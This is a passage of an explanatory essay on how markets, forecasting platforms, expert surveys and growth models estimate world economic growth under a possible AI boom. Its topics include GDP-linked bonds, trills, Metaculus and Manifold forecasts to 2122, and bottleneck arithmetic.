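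### Why the price is not a growth forecast

In the simplest case, a security makes one payment if growth exceeds a trigger. Ignoring any extra reward for risk, its price is

payment × chance of reaching the trigger × chance that the government then pays × discount factor

Suppose the payment is €100 and the discount factor is 0.8. A price of €24 is consistent with a 60% chance of reaching the trigger and a 50% chance of payment if it is reached. It is equally consistent with a 30% chance of reaching the trigger and certain payment. The price alone is therefore not enough to tell which growth forecast investors hold.

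The price of the same government's ordinary bonds helps separate default risk from expected growth, because those bonds carry default risk but have no growth trigger. However, ordinary bonds may overstate the default risk on GDP-linked securities, whose payments mostly fall due in a boom, when a government is more likely to be able to pay. On the other hand, a government can keep paying its ordinary bonds while disputing how to calculate GDP. Investors may also demand a discount for holding something they can't easily sell, and no other security isolates that discount.

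The price Greece paid to buy back its securities could reflect very different expectations. The maximum payment of €350 million every year from 2027 to 2042 would have been worth about €3.9 billion in 2025, discounted at 4% a year. Greece bought the securities back for about 4% of that. Investors might have seen a 4% chance that Greece would pay the maximum every year, or a much higher chance of a few small payments. They might also have expected Greece to buy the securities back before paying anything.

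The buyback option made the securities less valuable to anyone with unusual views about growth. From 2020, Greece could buy them back at any time at their average quoted price over the previous 30 trading days. An investor who foresaw an AI boom in the 2030s would profit only if other traders came to agree, or the payments began, before Greece used its option. Greek officials planned the purchase in secret so that speculators would not push up the price first.

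Those quoted prices also came from a thin market. The securities stopped trading on Greece's main electronic market for government debt in August 2019, although dealers could still trade them elsewhere. The quotes that set the buyback price came mainly from two Greek banks. The judge accepted an expert witness's finding that these quotes were fairly close to actual trade prices. Even so, a price that accurately reflects what a few dealers will pay may not combine the views of many forecasters.

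Ukraine's exchange is even harder to interpret. The new bonds have a face value of about $3.5 billion, which is 18% to 59% of what the government said it might have had to pay. But those payments would have been spread over 16 years, in a country that was at war and had defaulted in 2022. Holders could have expected very fast growth after the war and still preferred bonds with fixed payments.

### Shiller's shares in GDP

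The economist Robert Shiller has proposed that governments sell a simpler security, which would pay a fixed fraction of nominal GDP every year, forever or until the government bought it back in the market. Shiller and Mark Kamstra suggested a fraction of one trillionth, hence the name "trill". In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shiller on Trills* (2013), Shiller calculated that an American trill would have paid $15.09 in a then-recent year and a Canadian one C$1.72.

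Shiller mainly intended trills for retirement savings, according to VoxEU, because they would let pensions keep pace with the economy. In *The Case for Trills*, Kamstra and Shiller also argue that trills would stabilise government budgets, because payments would fall along with tax revenue in a recession.

A trill avoids several of the problems described above. It has no trigger or cap, so a decade of 30% annual real growth would multiply the yearly payment by almost 14, even without inflation. It also pays its holder every year, unlike an event contract, which locks up money until settlement. Governments could still default or change how they calculate GDP, though a small revision would change the payment slightly rather than cancel it.

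Even so, the price of a trill would not directly give expected growth. If investors require a yearly return r and expect nominal GDP to grow at a constant rate g, with r higher than g, then

price = next year's payment ÷ (r − g)

*Robert Shiller's Proposal for Trills* (2009), a blog post about a newspaper article by Shiller, gives a payment of $14 and a price of around $1,400. These figures imply that the return investors require exceeds expected growth by about one percentage point. Growth could be 4% with a required return of 5%, or 6% with a required return of 7%. If expected growth rose by half a point, the price would double if the required return stayed the same, but would not change if the required return also rose by half a point. Inflation-linked bonds could help separate inflation from real growth, but the extra return investors want for risk would still be unknown.

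The price would also depend heavily on the distant future. With growth of 4% and a required return of 5%, about half the value of a trill bought in 2026 would come from payments after 2100. A high price could therefore reflect optimism about growth in this century or the next.

No large market in GDP-linked securities has developed. The Court of Appeal heard that they were uncommon in 2005 and had not become much more common since, and that there had been no agreement on how to design them. This makes it hard for a market to start, because investors want a discount for holding an unfamiliar security with few buyers. The discount makes these securities an expensive way for governments to borrow, so too few governments issue them for investors to become familiar with them. Governments with good credit can sell ordinary bonds instead.

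Issuers also have a reason to retire these securities when growth starts to look likely, and Greece and Ukraine both did so to avoid larger payments later. Schulman (2015) mentions an earlier example from Bulgaria, which could buy back its GDP-linked bonds. A trill is less risky for a government than Ukraine's securities were, because it always pays the same small share of GDP. Ukraine owed nothing on growth of 3% but 40% of any growth above 4%. Still, a government expecting an AI boom would rather owe fixed payments than a share of the boom, and if a government offered to sell trills, investors would have to wonder what it knew about future growth.

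## Forecasting questions about world output in 2047, 2100 and 2122

Anyone can already forecast growth to 2100 on Metaculus or Manifold, but nobody can trade trills until a government issues them. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts and awards points for accuracy, while Manifold's users trade with play money. Users write many of the questions on both sites, so units, definitions and the number of forecasters vary widely.

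### The main questions on Metaculus

Two of the main Metaculus questions, *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (Metaculus, 2020) and *What will real Gross World Product be in 2100* (Metaculus, 2021), ask for total world output. A third, *What will world real GDP growth per capita be* (RyanBeck, 2022), asks for average growth per person from 2020 to each of five later years, ending with 2122. The other two depend on the arrival of advanced AI. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (Metaculus, 2020) concerns explosive growth, and *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (Metaculus, 2024) concerns growth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

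| Question | Forecasters | Median | Middle half | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What will real Gross World Product be in 2047, in trillions of 2020 US$?" | 52 | 348 | 191 to 1,115 | January–February 2025 |
| "What will real Gross World Product be in 2100, in trillions of 2020 USD?" | 27 | 396,000 | – | 16 October 2025 |
| "What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?" (2122) | 30 | 3.4% a year | 1.4% to 6.6% | 14 March 2025 |
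| World GDP growth of at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI | 174 | 58% | 25% to 75% (December 2024) | 30 October 2025 |
| "Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?" | 32 | 9.4% | 3.9% to 23.3% | 25 June 2025 |

For the question about 30% growth, the middle half shows how much forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance at 25% or less, and another quarter put it at 75% or more. For the other questions, the middle half is the range that has a 50% chance of containing the outcome, according to the combined forecast.

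The combined forecast for 2122 is far wider than the statistical ranges. It gives about a 35% chance that output per person will grow by more than 5% a year on average, a 15% chance that it will grow by more than 10%, and a 13% chance that it will shrink. The bell curve from Christensen and colleagues, which covers the period to 2100, gives about a 0.4% chance of growth above 5%.

These figures come from few people. Metaculus takes the median of users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, according to its *FAQ*. In October 2022, a fourth forecaster raised the median for 2122 from 4.0% to 10.2% a year. In December, a sixth lowered it from 9.6% to 6.0%. The median for growth after AGI fell from 9.4% in June 2025, when Metaculus listed 32 forecasters, to 7.6% on 10 November, when it listed 33.

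Question writers also have to define terms whose meanings may change over a century. RyanBeck counts as human only those who could have children with typical people of 2022, using medical help that could have existed in 1900. If no humans are left, the question resolves below the lowest value on the scale, −10% a year. Forecasters gave about a 2% chance of a result below that value.

Even a sensible definition of an event can be met when the event hasn't happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a 2021 blog post, describes a question on an older site about whether the American government would collapse by 2025. One accepted sign of collapse was a dollar so weak that an ounce of gold cost $2,500. Gold passed that price in 2024, but the government had not collapsed.

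### Manifold's markets

Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* has several versions with different deadlines, which use the same definition of explosive growth as Erdil and Besiroglu. In May 2025, the price implied a 25% chance before 2035, with 44 traders. In July, prices implied a 36% chance before 2040 and a 45% chance before 2043, the latter with 30 traders.

Few Manifold markets reach 2100, and those that do have less sensible prices. *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* is about whether output will rise about a hundredfold in a single year before 2100. In April 2025, its 14 traders put the chance at 35%. In September, Manifold traders gave a 28% chance that real growth would exceed 21% in at least one year this century. The first probability should not be higher than the second, because any year with growth above 10,000% also has growth above 21%.

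A trader who found both prices on the same day could buy YES on 21% growth for 28 and NO on 10,000% growth for 65. The pair would cost 93 and pay at least 100, a guaranteed profit of 7.5%. But that profit might take 75 years to arrive, a return of 0.1% a year, so even play money would be better used on a question that settles next month.

Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* stood at 10% in May 2025, with 16 traders. For output to grow tenfold by 2035, it would have to grow about 26% every year. If growth stayed at 3% a year until 2030, output would have to grow 54% a year for the remaining five years. The 10% may be too high, as prices for unlikely and distant events often are.

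### The Our World in Data tournament

RyanBeck's question was part of a tournament that Metaculus launched in 2022 with a grant from the FTX Future Fund. The tournament covered 30 measures of progress published by the website Our World in Data, including carbon emissions, nuclear warheads and the computing power used to train AI. According to Metaculus, forecasters predicted each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122.

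The public tournament was open to everyone on Metaculus and attracted an average of 19 forecasters per question. A separate group of about 20 "Pro Forecasters" answered 20 of the questions and explained their reasoning. Pros must rank in the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters, have at least a year's experience and have forecast on at least 75 questions that have since settled.

For output per person in 2023, the Pros started from the IMF's projections and expected a weak year. For 2032, most expected past trends to continue, though some expected a boost from AI. Some thought output per person could reach about $60,000 by 2052, which would require growth of 4.2% a year. They also worried about how statisticians would measure a boom. If automation makes many goods almost free, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further improvements in those goods count for less in real GDP.

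The forecasts for 2122 show how hard it is to think about a century of compounding. Metaculus reports that the Pros broadly expected most countries to be as advanced as Scandinavia is today. Taken literally, that means output per person of around $60,000, less than four times the 2020 world average. Reaching it requires growth of only 1.3% a year. The public median of 3.4% a year would multiply output per person by 31, to about $500,000.

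Metaculus also writes that some forecasters expected growth as high as 40% a year until 2122, which would make output per person 78,000 times as large, but these figures are inconsistent. Growth of 40% a year for 102 years would multiply output per person by about 800 trillion, while a 78,000-fold increase requires only 11.7% a year. Either figure could be wrong.

### Whether the forecasts agree with one another

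Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but it is possible to check whether forecasts contradict each other. The 2047 question first needs a unit. World output in 2020 was about $85 trillion at market exchange rates and $133 trillion at purchasing power parity, and the wording leaves open which applies. Over the 27 years to 2047, the answers imply these growth rates:

| Answer for 2047 | From $85 trillion (market rates) | From $133 trillion (purchasing power parity) |
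|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, $191 trillion | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Median, $348 trillion | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Upper quartile, $1,115 trillion | 10.0% | 8.2% |

The median forecast would imply close to ordinary growth if output is measured at purchasing power parity, but growth well above anything the world has sustained for that long if it is measured at market exchange rates.

Forecasts on a related question suggest that output is measured at market exchange rates. In Metaculus' *What will be the Gross World Product* (2022), 13 forecasters gave answers in the same units for several nearer years. The medians shown beside RyanBeck's question on 14 October 2025 were $101 trillion for 2025, $129 trillion for 2030 and $175 trillion for 2035. At market rates, the 2025 figure means growth of 3.5% a year from 2020, about right for a recovery from the pandemic, whereas at purchasing power parity it would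 mean a collapse. The figure also fits the IMF's estimate for 2025, cited in Gallup's *The Coming $100 Trillion*, of about $120 trillion, or just under $100 trillion in 2020 dollars.

The median for 2047 therefore most likely implies growth of 5.4% a year, although some forecasters may have had the other unit in mind. Gallup's analysts expect growth of 2.5% a year to 2050. At that rate, output would rise from $101 trillion in 2025 to only $174 trillion in 2047, so the Metaculus forecasters gave growth that slow less than a one-in-four chance.

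The next table continues to 2200, using Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2200*, which had 20 forecasters around December 2024.

| Period | Change in the median (trillions of 2020 dollars) | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 101 to 129 | 5.0% |
| 2030–2035 | 129 to 175 | 6.3% |
| 2035–2047 | 175 to 348 | 5.9% |
| 2047–2100 | 348 to 396,000 | 14.2% |
| 2100–2200 | 396,000 to 1,088,000 | 1.0% |

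Both medians can be reasonable despite the seemingly absurd jump to 14.2%, since nobody has to expect 53 years of such growth. The possibility of an AI boom has little effect on the median while the chance that it has already happened is below 50%, but once that chance passes 50%, the median reflects a world after the boom. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus for the first year of explosive growth was January 2055, which falls between 2047 and 2100. The 2025 median for Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) was also in that range, at December 2052.

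The forecast for 2122 doesn't fit the forecast for 2100. If the median for total output is right, output in 2100 will be at least 3,000 times its 2020 level. If the median for growth per person is right, output per person in 2122 will be only 31 times its 2020 level. Unless output collapses after 2100, both can be right only if there are nearly a trillion people or more by 2122, and the tournament's forecasters expected 8 or 9 billion. Production by AI workers doesn't resolve the conflict, because RyanBeck's question divides all output by the number of humans.

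The two groups may have held different views about AI. The wording of RyanBeck's question could also have misled people. Its title seems to refer to growth in the listed year, but the formula gives average growth since 2020. Someone who expected a boom in the 2050s and slow growth by 2122 might have entered a low number by mistake.

The answers for 2023 suggest that some people did misread it. The median in late October 2022 was 2.0%. Output per person had already grown by about 5% in 2021, so an average of 2.0% from 2020 to 2023 would have left growth of only about 1% for 2022 and 2023 combined. A forecast of 2.0% for 2023 alone would have been unremarkable.

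The questions about AGI are easier to reconcile. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* expected world output to grow 25% in a single year about four years after AGI. The November median for growth five years after AGI was 7.6%. If 7.6% is the annual average over the five years, total growth is 45%, and one year of 25% leaves 3.7% a year for the other four. Both medians could be right only if the boom had just begun or was brief.

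### Why people answer questions about 2100

Metaculus uses a "proper" scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect the most points by stating the probability they believe. One such rule is logarithmic. A forecaster who states a probability p scores ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the forecaster actually believes the probability is q, the expected score is

q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

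which is highest when p = q. Someone who believes 20% expects −0.50 points from stating 20% and −0.69 from stating 50%. This small reward for honesty arrives only when the question settles. A forecaster who will be dead by then earns nothing from either answer.

Even on short questions, proper scoring doesn't make people work hard. Astral Codex Ten reports a dispute over the rule Metaculus used in 2021, which on many questions gave points even to forecasters who were completely wrong. Critics said someone could earn more points by entering a thousand careless forecasts than by spending an hour on one good one. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site needed many forecasts, and that people who only wanted points would do best by copying the current median. Copied forecasts leave the median unchanged but make the crowd look larger and more certain than it is.

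The tournament paid for accuracy only on its short-range forecasts, offering $8,000 for 2023 and another $8,000 for 2025. For 2032, 2052 and 2122, it instead offered $4,000 for useful comments, which gave people a reason to explain their forecasts.

Manifold's traders can also sell early, which works best when evidence accumulates gradually. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a bet on global warming by 2121, where ten years of temperature readings could change the price. Growth figures also come out every year, but they might be of little use for predicting a boom that starts in 2070.

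Some people presumably answer because they enjoy it or want to make a point. Metaculus' *What will be the largest real Gross World Product* (2021) covers the next billion years and is due to settle in 9999, yet it still attracted 13 forecasters. People who care a lot about AI probably have more reason than others to forecast world output in 2100. If so, the median partly reflects who chose to answer, and more points or better scoring rules would not remove that bias.

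### What records on short questions can show

Astral Codex Ten suggests checking which long-range forecasts come from people with good records on short-range questions. The tournament's Pros come close to testing this idea, but selecting forecasters this way helps only if the same skills matter at both horizons. Careful reading, knowledge of past frequencies and a habit of admitting uncertainty should help with any question. Rethink Priorities found that newer and less dedicated forecasters were often overconfident, so experience should at least produce more realistic ranges.

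Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for current circumstances, but this method may not work for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it then did. Some experts regard these misses as one large error, because different areas of AI tend to advance together. Others suspect that the method itself is the problem.

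If they are right, a good record of forecasting elections and oil prices is weak evidence of accuracy on the part of a growth forecast that matters most. Even so, growth forecasts may not be too low, because AI could advance faster than forecasters expect and still take decades to raise output.

The record on growth itself is short. The first part of RyanBeck's question settled in February 2025 at 3.47%, the average yearly growth per person from 2020 to 2023. The final median forecast was 3.2%, and the result fell inside the middle half of the distribution, from 2.7% to 3.7%. But forecasters could change their answers until the end of 2023, when most of the outcome was already known. Fourteen months earlier, the median was much less accurate, at 2.0%.

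Existing comparisons of accuracy by horizon mostly cover questions of about a year or less, so they can't show how accuracy declines over decades. The tournament was better designed for this because people forecast the same measures at five horizons, but its first ten-year answers will arrive only after 2032. Astral Codex Ten mentions a study of 25-year forecasts as the one encouraging result, but the study tested humans, and its results may not apply to other subjects.

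### Forecasts made by AI

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which compares AI models with its human forecasters, and projected that AI would overtake the wider Metaculus community by April 2026 and its Pro forecasters by mid-2027. In May 2026, standard models were still only approaching the community's level, though specialised forecasting systems were ahead of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a competition with a four-month horizon, according to Hindustan Times. A forecaster at Mantic, a British company that builds AI forecasters, thought humans were still better at forecasting years ahead, but nobody has tested this properly.

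By late 2026, Metaculus also had a tool called Autocast, which produces an AI forecast for almost any question a user types in. The writer Richard Hanania tried it on a livestream with Metaculus' director of product, asking how likely AI is to kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A user could also ask about world output in 2100. Autocast solves the problem of motivating forecasters, since it can research a question about 2100 as easily as one about next month, but its long-range forecasts are no easier to check than a person's.

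Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence of accuracy. Astral Codex Ten describes asking two AI systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One, from the company FutureSearch, gave 7% after five minutes of research that cost $8. The other gave 8.8%, and a leading human forecaster gave 5% to 10%. All three could share the same mistake, especially if they relied on the same published sources and past frequencies.

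The questions about growth after AGI are also harder to forecast because they are conditional. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts expect gradual improvement. They also said that telling a model to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't work well, because the model raises its estimates for every AI question without reasoning through the consequences.

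AI forecasters could make contradictions between forecasts easier to find. For a few hundred dollars, someone could ask a model for total output, population and output per person in every decade to 2122, then ask again in different units. If the answers implied a trillion people, the model could revise them immediately. A model that forecast 2% growth throughout could pass this test and still miss a boom.

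Track records on real outcomes will take longer to build. Metaculus plans to publish AI forecasts for every question in its 2027 contest with Astral Codex Ten, but Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* asks for questions that can be answered by the end of that year. Training a model only on old text and asking it to forecast later decades would test long horizons sooner, but there is much less text from before 1950 than from after it.

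## Expert forecasts and growth models of an AI boom

A forecaster on Metaculus can predict an AI boom without explaining how it would happen. Economists have tried to explain the process with growth models, and one large survey asked experts to forecast AI progress separately from its effect on the economy.

### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI specialists worked for AI companies or on AI policy, and the superforecasters had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average.

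Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030, regardless of how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days.

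The table shows the economists' forecasts for American growth.

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Middle half of economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% to 3.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% to 4.5% |
| Overall forecast | – | 2.5% | 2.0% to 3.0% |

Weighting the three medians by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would typically raise the forecast by only 0.8 percentage points. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%.

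The first growth period ends in 2029, before the date for which the scenarios describe AI, so forecasts for 2045 to 2049 better show what respondents think advanced AI would do. The ranges below run from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| Group | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | Range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
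| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The top of the AI specialists' range is below 10%. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters predicted 7.6% world growth five years after AGI, more than twice the economists' 3.5%.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, including just two from the group of very well-known economists. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent but could not adjust for interest in AI. They also suspect that respondents stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

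### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Two economists can disagree about growth because they expect different AI or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues separated the two by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For the economists' forecasts to 2030, the shares were:

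| | Growth within a given scenario | Which scenario occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Of the variance that comes from disagreement between economists, 98% concerns how a given level of AI would affect growth. Forecasts from another panel run by the same institute support this result. In February 2026, its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

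Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and came to the opposite conclusion, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). Both conclusions could be right, because the collection and the survey compare different people. Cunningham's collection includes an economist who expects AI to affect about 5% of tasks within ten years and modellers who assume it will eventually do all of them. The survey mostly left out such extremes. Someone who expects AI in 2030 to be far beyond the rapid scenario could only choose "rapid", along with people who expect AI that barely meets that scenario's description.

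The scenarios also combine progress in cognitive work with progress in robotics. When respondents departed from the descriptions, they most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that respondents had similar scenarios in mind. But some of the low growth forecasts may therefore be for a world without the capable robots that the rapid scenario specifies.

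### How growth could accelerate

Most later work on explosive growth builds on Davidson's 2021 report or argues with it. His reasoning starts from a standard formula for output, Y:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and better technology raises it further. If extra output led to proportionally more capital and labour, and also to better technology, each round of growth would be faster than the last.

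A similar feedback loop ran for much of history. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. The loop ended when richer families began having fewer children. A modern economy can turn its output into machines but not into workers, so each additional machine adds less than the one before.

AI that could do any job would restore the loop, because companies could turn output into labour by building computers and running more copies of the AI. Labour would become a form of capital, and output would simply be A × K. The yearly growth rate of capital would be

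share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output, owns capital worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Its capital grows by 25% ÷ 3.5 − 5% = 2.1% a year, so replacing workers does not cause a boom by itself. Capital would grow by 9% a year if better technology doubled the output from each unit of capital, and by 31% if it raised that output fivefold.

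Such improvements require research, which becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the AI company Anthropic, uses an estimate implying that doubling the level of technology takes nearly nine times the research effort, and a fivefold improvement about 150 times. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, but an economy with AI researchers could build more of them as it grew. Better technology would then speed up growth, which would pay for more research.

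Later models kept this loop but changed how the economy enters it. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish the loop from two other sources of fast growth: rapid expansion of the AI workforce and the jump in output when AI takes over many tasks in a short time. In Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, which Cunningham summarises, tasks are automated in order of difficulty. If AI can do every task within 20 years, growth in the model reaches about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%.

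The research organisation Epoch AI built GATE, a model in which the amount of computing power determines how many tasks AI can do. Its *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model may exceed 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks, but that AI must do 50% to 70% of tasks for growth to exceed 30%. GATE assumes that investment follows the best plan for society. According to Cunningham, that plan included about $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025. Five of the largest American technology companies invested about $448 billion that year, by an Epoch estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

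None of these models establishes how much AI would speed up AI research. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists the possibilities as runaway growth, a faster trend, a one-time boost, or just enough extra effort to maintain the current trend.

### A bottleneck in numbers

An economy that automates most of its work can still depend on the work it hasn't automated. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) gives the example of manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies. If AI doubled their productivity, total output would rise by only 20%.

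Even that is probably too high, because it values all the extra output at today's prices. People would not want twice as much legal advice, so its price would fall. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, meaning that when one kind of work becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, people buy only about 5% more of it relative to the rest. If AI multiplies productivity by m in a share s of the economy, and workers stay in their present jobs, output is multiplied by

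1 ÷ (1 − s + s/m)

If workers instead move freely to wherever they are most useful, the multiple is

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/√m)²

The table applies these formulas to an economy in which AI improves 20% or 60% of the work.

| Productivity in the work AI improves | 20% of work, workers stay | 20% of work, workers move | 60% of work, workers stay | 60% of work, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
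| Rises tenfold | 1.22 | 1.34 | 2.17 | 2.88 |
| Becomes unlimited | 1.25 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 6.25 |

If AI can do 20% of the work, output can never rise by more than 56%, or 4.6% a year over ten years, however good the AI becomes. If it can do 60% and workers are free to move, the limit is equivalent to 20% a year for ten years. If AI did 95% of the work perfectly, output could rise twentyfold, equivalent to 35% a year for a decade, even if no workers moved. The share of work AI can do therefore matters much more than how well AI does it. These calculations leave out the extra capital and inventions that an AI boom would bring, so they understate the possible gains.

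They also help explain GATE's surprising result. Unlimited productivity in 30% of the work would double output if workers moved freely. If that doubling took four years, output would grow about 20% a year, but growth would then stop unless AI took over more work.

Bottlenecks can also delay a boom for a very long time. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks these bottlenecks, or "weak links", are the main reason economists and AI researchers expect such different growth. Like Karger and colleagues, Coey therefore attributes the disagreement to different views about economics.

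### The case against double-digit growth within 15 years

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider double-digit growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. They make this claim in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a September 2026 article that OODA Loop introduces under the same title. Moll has also made a wager on growth. Their claim is compatible with a high chance of explosive growth later in the century. Erdil and Besiroglu's odds, for example, cover the whole period to 2100.

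Economists who doubt an early boom usually begin with work that AI cannot do. The Korea Times lists child and elderly care, construction, hospitality and personal services. This premise is strong as long as AI is mainly software, but it weakens if robots improve quickly. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, has a different objection to low estimates. He argues that models that count only savings on existing tasks assume AI will do nothing new, and so leave out the value of new products.

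The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey most often gave slow adoption as their reason. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also expects AI to become extremely capable but to enter the economy more slowly, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). A counterargument is that AI spreads through computers that companies already own, and that it could do some of the work of reorganising businesses to use it.

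Evidence from companies so far supports both sides. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) summarises a survey of 6,000 executives by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues. About 70% of firms already used AI, which is fast for a new technology, but executives who used it averaged only an hour and a half a week. They reported little effect on productivity over the previous three years but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three. In the United States, that would raise annual growth in output per hour from 2% to about 4%, still far below double digits.

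AI also needs chips, data centres and power stations, which take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu examined production bottlenecks, regulation and seven other objections, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This does not show that the world could overcome these obstacles by 2040. A ten-year delay would hardly affect a forecast for 2100, but it could determine whether Moll and Imas are right.

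Some sceptics go further and argue that the planet could not support the output of a long boom, a difficulty that ordinary growth also faces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who notes that another century of growth at 3.5% would make the economy about 30 times larger, which today's resources could not support without profound changes in technology. Resource limits are therefore a better argument against very high output than against a decade of fast growth.

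No leading economy has grown by 10% a year for long. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu replies that poorer countries have often grown this fast while catching up. They did so largely by adopting technology and methods that already existed elsewhere, whereas the leading economies would have to develop new ones. Catch-up growth shows that a society can build factories, move workers and change its institutions quickly enough for double-digit growth, but not that AI can supply the inventions.

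The case for a delayed boom depends mostly on the premises about physical work and adoption. If robots remain limited and companies take decades to reorganise, the other arguments are hardly needed. If both premises are false, bottlenecks in energy and chips might still delay a boom, but a delay of 15 years would be harder to defend.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues used assumptions of this kind to model the American economy up to 2030. They built three scenarios and did not assign probabilities to them.

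| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of tasks done with AI, which is 4%, 12% and 30% in the three scenarios. Multiplying that share by the productivity gain, expressed as a natural logarithm (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), gives about 1.2%, 5.4% and 24%. This accounts for most of the increase in GDP, and the rest comes mainly from extra capital. Because the assumptions are multiplied together, small differences in several of them produce a large difference in output. The extreme scenario assumes two and a half times as many affected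 tasks as the modest one, three times as much use and a much larger productivity gain, and its effect on GDP is 20 times as large.

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, almost entirely from automating cognitive work. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios, because research still depends on physical tasks. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up, so it cannot produce Davidson's accelerating loop. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer thought the model underestimated AI's effect on technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

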